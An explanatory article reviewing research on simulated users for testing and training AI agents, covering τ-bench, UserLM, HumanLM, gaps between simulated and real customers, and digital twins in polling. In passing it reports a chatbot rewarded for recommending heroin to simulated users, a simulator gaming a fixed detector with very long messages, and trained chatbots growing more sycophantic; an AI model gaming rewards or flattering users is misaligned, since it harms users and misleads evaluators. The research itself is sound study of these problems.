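The last answer in the table is the most cautious. It permits only leaving Bob alone, because his present self objects to anything else. That seems right for conspiracy theories, but if the same numbers described a boy who hates his first piano lesson and loves every later one, the rule would forbid the lessons. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that two cases can have identical mathematics and still call for different verdicts, so the numbers alone can't show whether an influence is acceptable.

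People accept some deliberate attempts to change what others want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the example of public health campaigns against smoking, which treat the wish to smoke as partly a product of addiction and misinformation. Kanwal and Tran, quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), go further and argue that alignment should be about regulating how AI systems influence people's preferences over time. Such regulation would still require someone to decide which influences to allow.

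One way to decide whether an AI system should follow a person's changed view is to look at how the change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) applies this to people whose moral judgements shift between one survey and the next. The system should follow someone's later view if she changed her mind after thinking harder about the cases, but should perhaps keep to the earlier one if she had stopped considering all the information. Her answers might be the same either way, so a system that records only her answers could not determine which view to follow.

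## How are simulated users built?

The users who rewarded a chatbot for recommending heroin were simulations, so nobody came to harm. Most simulated users have more ordinary problems. One of them, Mia Li, has a flight to Los Angeles and wants to go to San Francisco instead. She is a customer in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that the AI company Sierra released in June 2024. (An agent here is a language model that can take actions through software as well as talk.)

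### One customer's conversation

A second language model plays Mia. Its prompt gives her name, her goal, a fallback (cancel and rebook if the airline won't change the flight) and a concise way of speaking. The agent can't see this prompt and has to find out what she wants by talking to her. The agent has tools for looking up bookings and buying tickets, and the airline's rules, which forbid changing the cheapest tickets or cancelling them more than 24 hours after booking.

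The two models exchange messages until the simulated customer ends the conversation. A program then compares the airline's database with the one correct final state. If the rules forbid what the customer wants, that state may be an unchanged database. The program also searches the agent's messages for any information the task required the agent to give (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026). The agent must pass both checks. The benchmark has 50 airline tasks and 115 for an online shop.

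Developers could hire people to play the customers, but that is slow, and *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls the cost prohibitive. With a simulator, developers can give every new version of an agent the same tasks and repeat each task to see how reliably the agent succeeds, without its failures affecting real customers. They can also train the agent by rewarding it when it passes these simulated tasks.

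If the model playing Mia never mentions San Francisco, the agent will fail even without making a mistake. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated customers behave like real ones by having 451 people take the customer's role.

### Agendas and dialogue acts

Researchers simulated users for earlier dialogue systems, such as restaurant finders. These simulators mostly chose *dialogue acts*, which are labels such as "inform: Italian food" or "request: phone number". *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) describes early versions that used recorded dialogues to estimate the probability of each user act given the system's last act. A user simulated this way might request Italian food, then Chinese when the system asked again. *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*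 (2016) attributes this incoherence to the model reacting only to the system's last act.

In 2007, Jost Schatzmann and colleagues gave the simulated user a goal and an agenda. Suppose the goal is to find a cheap Italian restaurant and get its phone number. The agenda is a stack of pending acts, with "inform: Italian" and "inform: cheap" near the top, "request: phone number" below them and "bye" at the bottom. At each turn, the simulator takes one or more acts off the top to form its reply. If the system offers an Indian restaurant, the simulator puts a correction on top of the stack.

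*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) points out that this method is a probabilistic framework, although many researchers call it rule-based. Its designers can write the probabilities by hand or estimate them from data. Either way, the simulated user can do only what the designers listed. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) named the gap between simulated users and people as the main limitation of training dialogue systems this way.

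### Giving a general model a part to play

Developers now usually build a simulated user as τ-bench does, by writing a persona and a goal into the prompt of a general language model, which then writes the user's messages. This requires no training, and the simulated user can talk about anything. However, the model has to keep track of the goal by itself, and it often makes mistakes. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports an error rate of 40% for the simulated customers in τ-bench's shop, including 12% with critical errors.

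They reduced this in their new telecom tasks by giving the simulated customer a mock phone, which the simulator operates through software. When a customer's mobile data has stopped working and the agent suggests checking airplane mode, the simulator looks up the phone's setting, so it has less need to make things up. The error rate in these tasks was 16%, with 6% critical. Some customers also have a persona with little technical knowledge, which makes them harder to help.

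Zheng and colleagues brought back the agenda, a stack of goals. In their simulator, a language model updates the stack, then writes a message that fits it. The model can only add an item, remove one, change one or wait. With a large Qwen3 model, this raised a score for following the customer's instructions from 73 to 91 out of 100 on the shop tasks. On a less demanding set of tasks, the score rose only from 88 to 92, and for some smaller models it fell slightly. The same Qwen3 model also served as the agent and the judge.

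### Why a good assistant makes a poor user

Some failures occur because the model was trained to be an assistant. Developers train assistants to be thorough, cooperative and clear, whereas people type as little as they can and often leave things out. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested how well assistants stay in the user's role. In one test, the user asks for the nickname of the monster that Beauty loved and lists some possible answers. The assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A real user would be unlikely to know the answer, but GPT-4o, playing the user, offered one in 61% of such tests.

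Models playing users were also easily diverted. For example, a user who wanted to know who sang a song should have declined when the assistant couldn't name the singer and suggested exploring unusual instruments instead. Across 2,000 such cases, GPT-4o kept to its original question 71% of the time. Naous and colleagues suspect that models are diverted because of the same tendency to please people that makes assistants sycophantic. Assistants prompted to play users also rarely ended a conversation when the real user had. A more capable assistant wasn't reliably a better user, since GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini on only two of six measures.

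*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of excessive thoroughness. A traveller has ten preferences, including outdoor seating because of COVID, and the conversation opens with the other speaker asking how they are. The real person replied that they were all right, while the assistant model playing the traveller replied that it was in town for the day and wanted recommendations, preferably COVID-friendly ones with outdoor seating. An agent tested on such users gets little practice at finding out what people want.

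### Training on the user's side

Naous and colleagues trained a model to act as a user from the start. They took 384,336 conversations between people and ChatGPT from WildChat, a public collection, and had GPT-4o write a short summary of what each user wanted. They then trained a small model, UserLM, to write each of the user's messages from this summary and the conversation so far. The model also learned to produce a marker after the last answer to end the conversation. The training set had about a million examples.

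They kept the summaries vague because a simulator given all the details would just repeat them, while one given no summary couldn't be steered towards a particular task. They also started from a *base model*, which is trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, because this worked better than retraining an assistant.

UserLM offered an answer to its own question in 6% of tests. A program that detects AI-written text gave UserLM's messages an average 80% chance of being written by a human, compared with 90% for real users' messages and at most 3% for messages from assistants prompted to act as users.

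GPT-4o scored 57.4% on maths and programming tasks when working with these simulated users, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic. But it may be lower partly because UserLM conveyed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and often added demands of its own, such as a ban on certain built-in functions.

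A successor, UserLM-2.0, addresses this with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring outputs more likely. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, score each simulated conversation as follows:

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's points that the simulator conveys. Naturalness is 1 if a detector classifies the conversation as real, and 0 otherwise. Termination adds 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation after all the user's points have come up, and subtracts 0.2 if it ends the conversation too soon. A simulator that conveys four of five points, produces a conversation classified as real and ends it too soon scores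 0.8 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.6.

The researchers retrained the detector every 25 steps. When they left it fixed, the simulator learned within 75 steps to fool it with a few very long messages, which other detectors easily recognised as artificial.

Gul and colleagues call a conversation valid if it passes the quality check, ends properly, covers at least 80% of the user's points and is rated human by at least one of three detectors. By this measure, 46% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 13% for the original UserLM and 80% for real conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted to play a user, scored 7%, mainly because it sounded artificial. UserLM-2.0's starting point scored 28%, and the improvement came mostly from staying on task. Reinforcement learning made the simulator easier for two of the three detectors to identify, including one trained specifically to spot it.

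### Inferring a state of mind first

A model that imitates someone who uses a lot of emojis may learn the emojis and get her opinions backwards. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLM*, try to avoid this by training a simulator to work out what a person thinks and feels before it writes her reply. HumanLM describes a person's state along six dimensions. One of the posts in their study is by a father who cancelled a family holiday because his stepdaughters had hidden his daughter's passport, so that she would stay at home and babysit. The states of someone replying to him might look like this:

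| Dimension | What it describes | Possible state |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A general assumption about people or the world | People repeat what they get away with |
| Goal | What she is trying to do with her reply | Reassure the father |
| Value | What she thinks should matter | Treating all the children fairly |
| Stance | How far she agrees with a particular claim or action | Strongly supports cancelling the holiday |
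| Emotion | A feeling, its strength and its object | Moderate anger at the stepdaughters |
| Communication | How she builds her reply | A blunt verdict, then reasons |

The simulator receives the post and a profile of the person replying. Another model writes most of these profiles from up to 20 of the person's earlier replies, so the simulated user is a rough digital twin of that person. During training, the simulator sometimes writes a full reply and sometimes only one of the six states. It makes four attempts each time. A judge, GPT-5 mini, compares all four with the person's real reply and scores each from 0 to 1. Training makes attempts with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. If the scores are 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.5, so the first attempt becomes more likely and the last two become less likely.

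Wu and colleagues score states such as stance and emotion separately because the simulator can't learn which part to change from a single score for the whole reply. For example, one attempt might have the right stance and the wrong emotion, and another the reverse, yet both could get 0.5. After training, the simulator reasons about the person's likely states and then writes a reply that combines them.

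Nobody recorded what the people who wrote the real replies believed or felt, so the judge can check only whether a state fits the text, and several states may fit equally well. Someone who writes "what a promising start" about a new policy could be furious or amused. HumanLM therefore learns states that would explain what people write, much as inverse reinforcement learning finds rewards that would explain their actions.

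To test the method, Wu and colleagues built a benchmark called Humanual, with 216,000 responses from 26,000 users. It includes comments on news videos, book reviews, Reddit replies about personal dilemmas, responses to political blogs, messages to chatbots and emails from the energy company Enron. A judge picks out one to three key points in the real response, scores how well the simulated response matches each one, and averages the scores. The judge then subtracts a penalty for anything irrelevant or contradictory. For example, if the scores for two points are 1 and 0.4, their average is 0.7, and a penalty of 0.2 reduces the final score to 0.5, or 50 out of 100.

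HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100. The same model scored 9.5 without training, 6.5 after training to imitate real replies, and about 10.4 after reinforcement learning on whole replies alone. The paper's headline improvement of 16.3% is relative to the best competing method on each dataset, and amounts to a few points. The judge was strict, and people wouldn't repeat their own replies exactly either, so it is hard to know how high a score is possible. On messages to chatbots, which matter most for testing assistants, HumanLM scored 6.1 and the best competing method 5.8.

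In a live study, 111 people described their values and how they handle conflict, then replied to a Reddit post. Each compared their own reply with those of three simulators that were given only the description and the post. Participants judged HumanLM's reply the most similar in 41% of cases, compared with 31% and 28% for the other two. The paper gives two different figures, 56% and 69%, for the share of participants who found HumanLM's reply mostly similar or nearly identical to their own. Before comparing, participants described their own reply along the six dimensions HumanLM was trained to match, which may have drawn their attention to those dimensions.

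### One model, many speakers

Kang and colleagues argue that a base model can already simulate people, because it has learned to continue text by a vast number of different writers. They call such a model a *persona mixture model* and describe the human conversation that it approximates with this formula:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is the next message, c is the conversation so far, and z is everything about the speaker that isn't in the text, such as personality, mood and goals. The formula averages over all the speakers who might have written the conversation, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

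Suppose the conversation so far implies that the user is patient with probability 0.7 and impatient with probability 0.3. Patient users say thank you 60% of the time and impatient ones 10%, so the chance of a thank-you is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. If a few curt messages raise the probability of an impatient user to 0.95, the chance falls to about 0.13. Kang and colleagues call narrowing the range of likely users in this way *binding*. They do it with samples of a person's own conversation, while earlier work used long life stories. A short list of traits, such as age and occupation, fits so many people that two runs with the same list may produce very different characters.

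On this account, assistant training makes models worse at simulating users because it replaces many speakers with one consistent voice. Kang and colleagues compared base models with their assistant versions on five collections of conversations. For three of the collections, they measured how closely two bodies of text overlap, with 1 meaning the two are indistinguishable. Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97, and the assistant versions scored substantially lower. In the travel task, assistants mentioned three to seven times as many preferences per message as people or base models did.

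This doesn't necessarily conflict with HumanLM's results, in which imitation did worst, because the two studies measure different things. Suppose 60% of readers support the father and 40% don't. A simulator that takes his side 60% of the time reproduces the split in opinion, but if it knows nothing else about individual readers, it matches their views only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A simulator that always takes his side matches their views 60% of the time, but leaves out the 40% who don't support him. The first is better for testing a chatbot on a whole population, and the second is better for guessing one reader's reply.

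Base models also wander off topic and lose track of a user's goal in long conversations. Kang and colleagues pair one with an assistant model. The base model writes several possible messages, and the assistant model picks one without changing a word. This method kept nearly all of the base model's variety and came closest to real users' sequences of dialogue acts. But the pair was tested on writing the next message in a real conversation, so the results are less informative about whether it could pursue a goal from beginning to end.

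Both kinds of model were trained on far more text than most of the people they simulate have read, and they struggle to simulate a student who doesn't know a fact or uses the wrong method. Base models reproduce many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people make them. Kang and colleagues are exploring a version in which the supervising model estimates how likely the simulated person is to know something in the base model's response. If she probably wouldn't know it, the base model has to try again without it.

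## Do simulated users behave like real people in conversation?

In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered in two full sentences and apologised for not remembering the order number. A person with the same instructions typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The simulated customer took three messages to return the purifier, and the person took eight.

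The person was one of 451 Americans in a study that Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published in March 2026. Each took the simulator's place as a τ-bench customer, talked to the same agent, GPT-5.2, and then rated it. Three separate groups covered all 165 tasks. The researchers also ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent, so any difference in the results should come from the customer.

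### How the index works

The study's User-Sim Index is the average of six scores, each out of 100. Four of them describe behaviour: how customers write, how much information they give and when, how they handle uncertainty and questions, and how they react when things go wrong. Each combines several simple measures, such as the share of messages containing "please", "thanks" or "sorry". For each measure, the researchers compare the simulator's value, M, with the human value, H:

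score = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives a score of 48. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages and GPT-4o in 1.0%, which gives a score of 7.

The fifth score measures how far the agent's success rate with simulated customers differs from its success rate with people at each of five levels of task difficulty. An average difference of 12 points gives a score of 88. The sixth score compares the ratings that models and people give to the same conversations.

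| Customer | Style | Information | Uncertainty and questions | Reactions | Success rates | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 88.9 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
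| UserLM | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 61.7 |
| HumanLM | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 80.8 | 61.6 | 46.9 |

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 for people. The human score comes from comparing the three groups of people with one another, so it is a realistic ceiling. Simulators fell furthest short on style.

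### An easy customer

The simulators were more talkative than people and more uniformly polite, and they tended to tell the agent everything at once. UserLM included an average of 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, in each message, while people gave 2.6. Simulators were also quicker to give in. When the agent opened the wrong reservation, one person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that booking. GPT-4o proposed a different course of action in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people, who were more likely to complain. The researchers counted proposals and complaints throughout the conversation, not just after the agent's mistakes, so these figures are only a rough guide to how customers react to errors.

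All this makes the agent's job easier. GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, and its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. A company that relied on the higher figure would expect about 22 failures in every hundred conversations, when the actual number would be about 36.

GPT-5.1 also rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance 18% higher. It was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the agent had completed the task.

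People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They thought 71% of the conversations that failed the check were successes, and a third of those that passed were failures or only partial successes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check misses much of what customers care about. They are probably right, since the check can't distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal. But customers can also be mistaken about what an agent has done, as the simulated ones in Kongsilp's experiment often were.

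The 451 people were also playing a role. Someone whose own holiday depends on a booking may be more stubborn than a paid participant. If so, the gap between simulated users and real people is larger than the study measured.

### Newer models, better prompts and special training

Among OpenAI's models, newer ones were generally better at playing customers, with scores rising from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Other companies' models did not show this pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 13 points higher than the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the small Claude 3 Haiku (61.8) scored higher than Claude Opus 4 (59.2). This fits the earlier finding that training a model to be a good assistant can make it worse at simulating users.

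The researchers also tried correcting GPT-5-mini's habits with a new prompt, which told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the model used even more dashes. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The prompt corrected some habits but made others worse, though a test of one prompt on 50 tasks can't show that prompting never works.

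Training models to simulate users or talk like people did not help either. The four models trained this way scored between 46.9 and 67.2, and HumanLM came last of all 31. UserLM sometimes switched roles and introduced itself as a customer service agent. Agents succeeded less often with these four models than with people, which the researchers attribute to the models' trouble following complicated instructions.

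HumanLM beat every competing method in its developers' own tests, but most of those tests required only a single reply to a post, comment or email. A τ-bench customer, such as one returning an air purifier, has to remember an order number, give it when asked and pursue a goal over many messages. What HumanLM learned about people's opinions was little use for this, and it did worst on giving information, with a score of 19.5.

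### The range of real behaviour

The index compares averages, which can hide a lack of variety. If half of all customers said "please" in every message and half never did, a simulator whose customers all said it in every second message would get a perfect score for politeness.

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared the full range of behaviour of real and simulated users. They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, and gave 24 simulators the same goals as the real users. A model then described how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers, and a program sorted these descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour. Comparing the groups shows where a simulator differs from real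 users. It may miss a kind of user, for example if 3% of real users give curt orders and no simulated users do, or it may produce many users of a kind that is rare or absent among real ones.

The mismatch is measured as a divergence, which is 0 when real and simulated users are spread over the groups in the same proportions. Two sets of real users with similar goals had a divergence of 0.03 in coding and 0.02 in writing. The best simulators had a divergence from real users of 0.25 in coding and 0.41 in writing, and the worst had 0.61 and 0.66. In coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who rejected a solution or asked for an alternative. It did not reproduce the terse and commanding users, and it invented users who gave many greetings and thanks.

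A simulator's score in one setting is evidently a poor guide to its score in another. HumanLM and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both among the five lowest scorers on the User-Sim Index, but they tied with GPT-5.4 as the best simulators of coding users. On writing, HumanLM came fifth. UserLM came first, but it had been trained on WildChat, which may have given it an unfair advantage.

Mixing simulators can widen the range of behaviour. When Mehri and colleagues picked Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 at random to simulate the user in each coding conversation, the divergence fell from 0.25 to 0.23. Mixing two simulators that behaved alike did not help.

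### When the assistant disagrees

A simulator could also reproduce the full range of behaviour but at the wrong moments. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested this on WildChat conversations in which a user had stated a position and the chatbot had challenged or endorsed it. Huang gave simulators the conversation up to that point and compared the simulators' replies with the real user's in 1,777 cases where both had replied.

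Real users disputed or rejected what the chatbot said after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, did so after 27.1% of each. After a challenge, it often wrote something like "I meant ..." and restated its request. Some of these messages were disguised insistence, and counting them as insistence would reduce the difference between Luna and real users from 12 percentage points to between 5 and 8.

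Luna seemed to respond mainly to whether the chatbot was right. It pushed back on 21% of the chatbot's challenges that another model judged correct and 49% of those judged incorrect. Real users pushed back at similar rates on both (19% and 24%). In one conversation, Luna even argued against the belief of the user it was playing. The user believed that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed that an outside observer never sees it happen. The real user went on defending the theory, while Luna explained why the theory was wrong.

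Tests of sycophancy need a user who insists on something false, and a simulated user who mostly objects to real errors will rarely do that.

Showing Luna real replies from similar conversations didn't help. Instructing it to use only the knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the chatbot agreed, brought the effect of a challenge close to its effect on people. Luna still disputed challenges it judged wrong, though. Other simulators did better without special instructions. A challenge raised pushback by 17 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 20 points for Claude Opus 5.5, not far from the 12 points for people, but both models pushed back at least twice as often as people overall. The simulators in τ-bench complained too little and most in this test objected too much, so simulated users aren't always too cooperative.

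Language models did all the labelling in Huang's study, and the main result depends partly on which model did it. When Huang tried two other models as judges, one model's labels also showed Luna reacting less than people to being challenged, but the other's showed almost no difference.

### Customers who don't buy

In τ-bench, both the simulators and the people standing in for them were told what to want, but real customers can lose interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a match for an adult child. Payment records showed that 793 of these customers made a purchase.

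Chen stopped 374 of these conversations at up to three points each, gave a simulator the parent's profile and the conversation so far, and asked it to write the parent's next message. A model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages scored higher than the real ones by an average of 0.09 points for parents who later paid and 0.40 for those who never did. Non-buyers resisted in 25% of their real messages and 14% of their simulated ones. For example, where a parent had written "Busy", the simulator asked about the price. The simulated non-buyers rarely decided to buy, but they considered it much more often than the real ones did.

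When Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient, the average error fell almost to zero. The simulator was now slightly too keen for parents who would not buy (0.10) and too reluctant for those who would (−0.19), so the difference between the two groups hardly changed. Chen concludes that prompting only moves the error from one group to the other.

That conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect simulator would show some difference of this kind. Suppose that at some point in the conversation half of all parents have privately decided to leave. A simulator given only the conversation and a profile can't distinguish them from the other half. At best, it can sound reluctant half the time, so it will sound too keen for those who leave and too reluctant for those who stay. The instructed simulator erred in exactly these directions. More convincingly, the simulator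 without special instructions sounded too keen on average across both groups.

The excess was largest after a sales pitch. Real parents responded by considering the offer 45% of the time, and simulated ones 75%. After a neutral question, the rates were 4% and 5%. A developer who tested or trained sales agents on these simulated parents would therefore greatly overestimate how well pitching works. These results come from one company and one culture, in which people often refuse indirectly, and they rely on a language model's judgement of how keen each message was.

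### When simulators agree

A developer who distrusts one simulator can use several and trust the results they agree on, but only if the simulators make different mistakes. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models from four families answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries and compared the results with real surveys. Errors shared by all six models accounted for 58% of the variation in their errors.

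Comparing simulators with each other can't reveal an error they all share; finding it requires real answers from people. If the true figure is 50% and all six simulators estimate 70%, they agree perfectly but are all 20 points too high. Zerhoudi used people's answers from seven countries to estimate the shared error on each question, then subtracted it from the simulators' estimates for the other five countries. This reduced the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 points but left the disagreement between simulators unchanged.

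Disagreement is still a useful warning. Zerhoudi found that a badly wrong estimate showed more disagreement than an acceptable one 71% of the time for a single country's answers and 87% of the time for differences between two countries, compared with 50% by chance. About two-thirds of the shared error was the same in every country, so taking the difference between two countries cancelled it out.

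These were survey answers, and nobody has yet measured shared error in the same way for conversations. But there are signs of it there too, as simulators often resemble one another far more than they resemble people. In the coding and writing study, 30% of comparisons between two simulators gave a divergence below 0.10, while every simulator diverged from real users by at least 0.25.

### Is it enough to rank systems correctly?

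A simulated user may not need to be lifelike to help someone choose between two chatbots. If it makes every chatbot look better than it is by a similar amount, it could still show which one is better, but not whether either is good enough to release.

There is some evidence for this defence. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with one of nine assistants on a maths problem or a document and then rated it. GPT-4o then played the same users, and another model rated the assistants. Averaged by assistant and type of task, the two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. When the simulator also had a detailed profile of each user's knowledge, preferences and way of writing, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70, at less than 3% of the cost of using people. But the profiles came from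 the real users' conversations, which had to be collected first. People also rated all the assistants about equally on documents, apart from two weak ones, so the document correlations may show little more than that the simulated ratings were lower for those two. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that simulators trained to give feedback predicted the human ratings of these conversations better than prompted ones.

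In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiment on people and on their digital twins. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier, and had each talk to four versions of a small Llama model without knowing which was which. The version trained on the person's own earlier ratings won the most first choices (31.8%), followed by a version trained on everyone's ratings (28.5%), the original model (22.0%) and a version given only a description of the user (17.7%). Most of the benefit therefore came from learning what people in general like, and adapting to the individual added little. Both trained versions were also more sycophantic than the others, and people rewarded them for it.

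The twins, played by GPT-4o, ranked the four versions in the same order as people did, and the strength of their preferences correlated 0.98 with people's. They were much worse at predicting individuals. A twin picked its person's favourite 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 68.8% for how often people's own ratings agreed with their rankings. When the twins judged the real person's conversations, their accuracy rose only to 40.1%, and they swapped the top two versions. The matching order is also limited evidence because there were only four versions to rank. People and twins both preferred longer answers, which the trained versions gave, so the twins may have got the order right partly by sharing that bias.

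The twins were biased towards whichever version came first, choosing it in 44.9% of cases and the last version in 7.2%. This would have distorted the overall ranking if Kirk and colleagues had not shuffled the order. In conversation, the twins preferred stock topics such as universal basic income, while people also brought up abortion and immigration. When people became more flattering, the chatbot tended to become more flattering in its next message, but when twins did, it tended to become less flattering. A test on twins could therefore miss flattery that builds up between a chatbot and a real user.

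Research on search engines supports the claim that a simulator's realism is separate from its ability to rank systems. Zerhoudi's *SimEval-IR* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.09) between how easily a program could tell simulated searchers from real ones and how well the simulators ranked search systems. On one dataset, the simulator that was easiest to detect also ranked the systems most accurately. A simulator that clicked on results near the top of the page, whether or not they were relevant, ranked the systems no better than chance. The ten systems differed only in how much random noise Zerhoudi had added to a correct ranking, so a simulator that recognised relevant results was almost certain to rank the systems correctly.

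A simulator can be unrealistic in many ways and still rank systems correctly, as long as its errors affect every system equally. The matchmaking study describes an error that favours some systems over others. If one sales agent pitches constantly and another asks patient questions, simulated parents will make the first look better than it is, and could put it ahead of the second even if the second sells more to real parents. Chen did not compare rival agents, so nobody knows how often this happens.

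Standard checks may not detect such errors. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as changing their goal or telling them to approve broken work. They tested whether four existing sets of measures, adapted to users who were having software and documents made for them, would detect these faults. The measures from the Carnegie Mellon study detected none, and the other three sets detected five or six each. None of the four detected a simulated user that favoured one agent, although this changed the agents' ranking. The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, but were designed with such faults in mind. The researchers also tested six simulators on 351 real sessions, and the one that ranked agents best was not the one that most resembled the users.

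Finding out whether a simulator ranks systems as people would requires testing with people. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* argues that ranking known systems correctly is necessary but far from sufficient, because new systems may differ from each other in ways the known ones did not. The Carnegie Mellon researchers suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. If the agents are sales agents, the people testing them would have to be free not to buy.

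## How well do simulations predict the answers of groups and of individuals?

Simulated poll respondents only have to answer questions, whereas the simulated customers used to test sales agents must hold a conversation. Pollsters have good reason to want simulated respondents, because only 0.5 to 2% of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts, as Morris, Leff and Enns note in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (2026). They tested popular kinds of simulated respondent in four experiments for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, and concluded that none could replace real respondents.

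Other researchers have reached more favourable conclusions, partly because they used simulations to estimate what Americans think on average, which is much easier than predicting what one particular American thinks.

### Average answers and average effects

Even average answers can be inaccurate. Pew Research Center, which polls the American public, says that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republicans less well than Democrats, and understate how much people disagree. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people's average answers with those of their digital twins on 164 measures. The averages differed by about 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from asking only ten people. Adding more twins would hardly reduce this error, because the twins share most of it.

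An experiment measures the difference between two averages, so a simulation error that affects both equally cancels out. For *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. They had GPT-4 answer as a range of Americans would after seeing each version of the materials, then compared its average answers between versions. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues on nearly the same collection, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects, and human forecasters did no better.

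Simulated effects that correlate highly with the real ones separate large effects from small ones, but they can still be the wrong size. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran five published experiments on 1,052 people and on simulations of the same people. When the simulations had only demographic information, they overstated the effects by a median factor of 8.2. With much richer information, the simulated effects correlated 0.92 with the real ones but were still overstated by a median factor of 4.9. One experiment had almost no effect on people (0.04 standard deviations) but a clear effect on the demographic simulations (0.23).

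Researchers who use simulations to plan a study can recruit too few people if the simulation overstates the effect. By a standard calculation, a study needs about 390 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If a simulation overstates that effect by a factor of 4.9, the same calculation gives about 17 people per group, and a study of that size will probably miss the effect.

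Simulations also have trouble with interactions, where an effect depends on another factor, such as when a warning puts off young people but not old ones. *The AI interviewer* summarises a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

A model may also have been trained on reports of the experiment it is predicting. Many of the studies that Ashokkumar and colleagues used were published after GPT-4's training data ended, so memory can't explain all of its success. But Peng and colleagues found signs of memory in their twins when they tested people's tendency to keep whichever option is preselected for them. The twins strongly reproduced this tendency in a famous version of the experiment but failed to do so in a new one.

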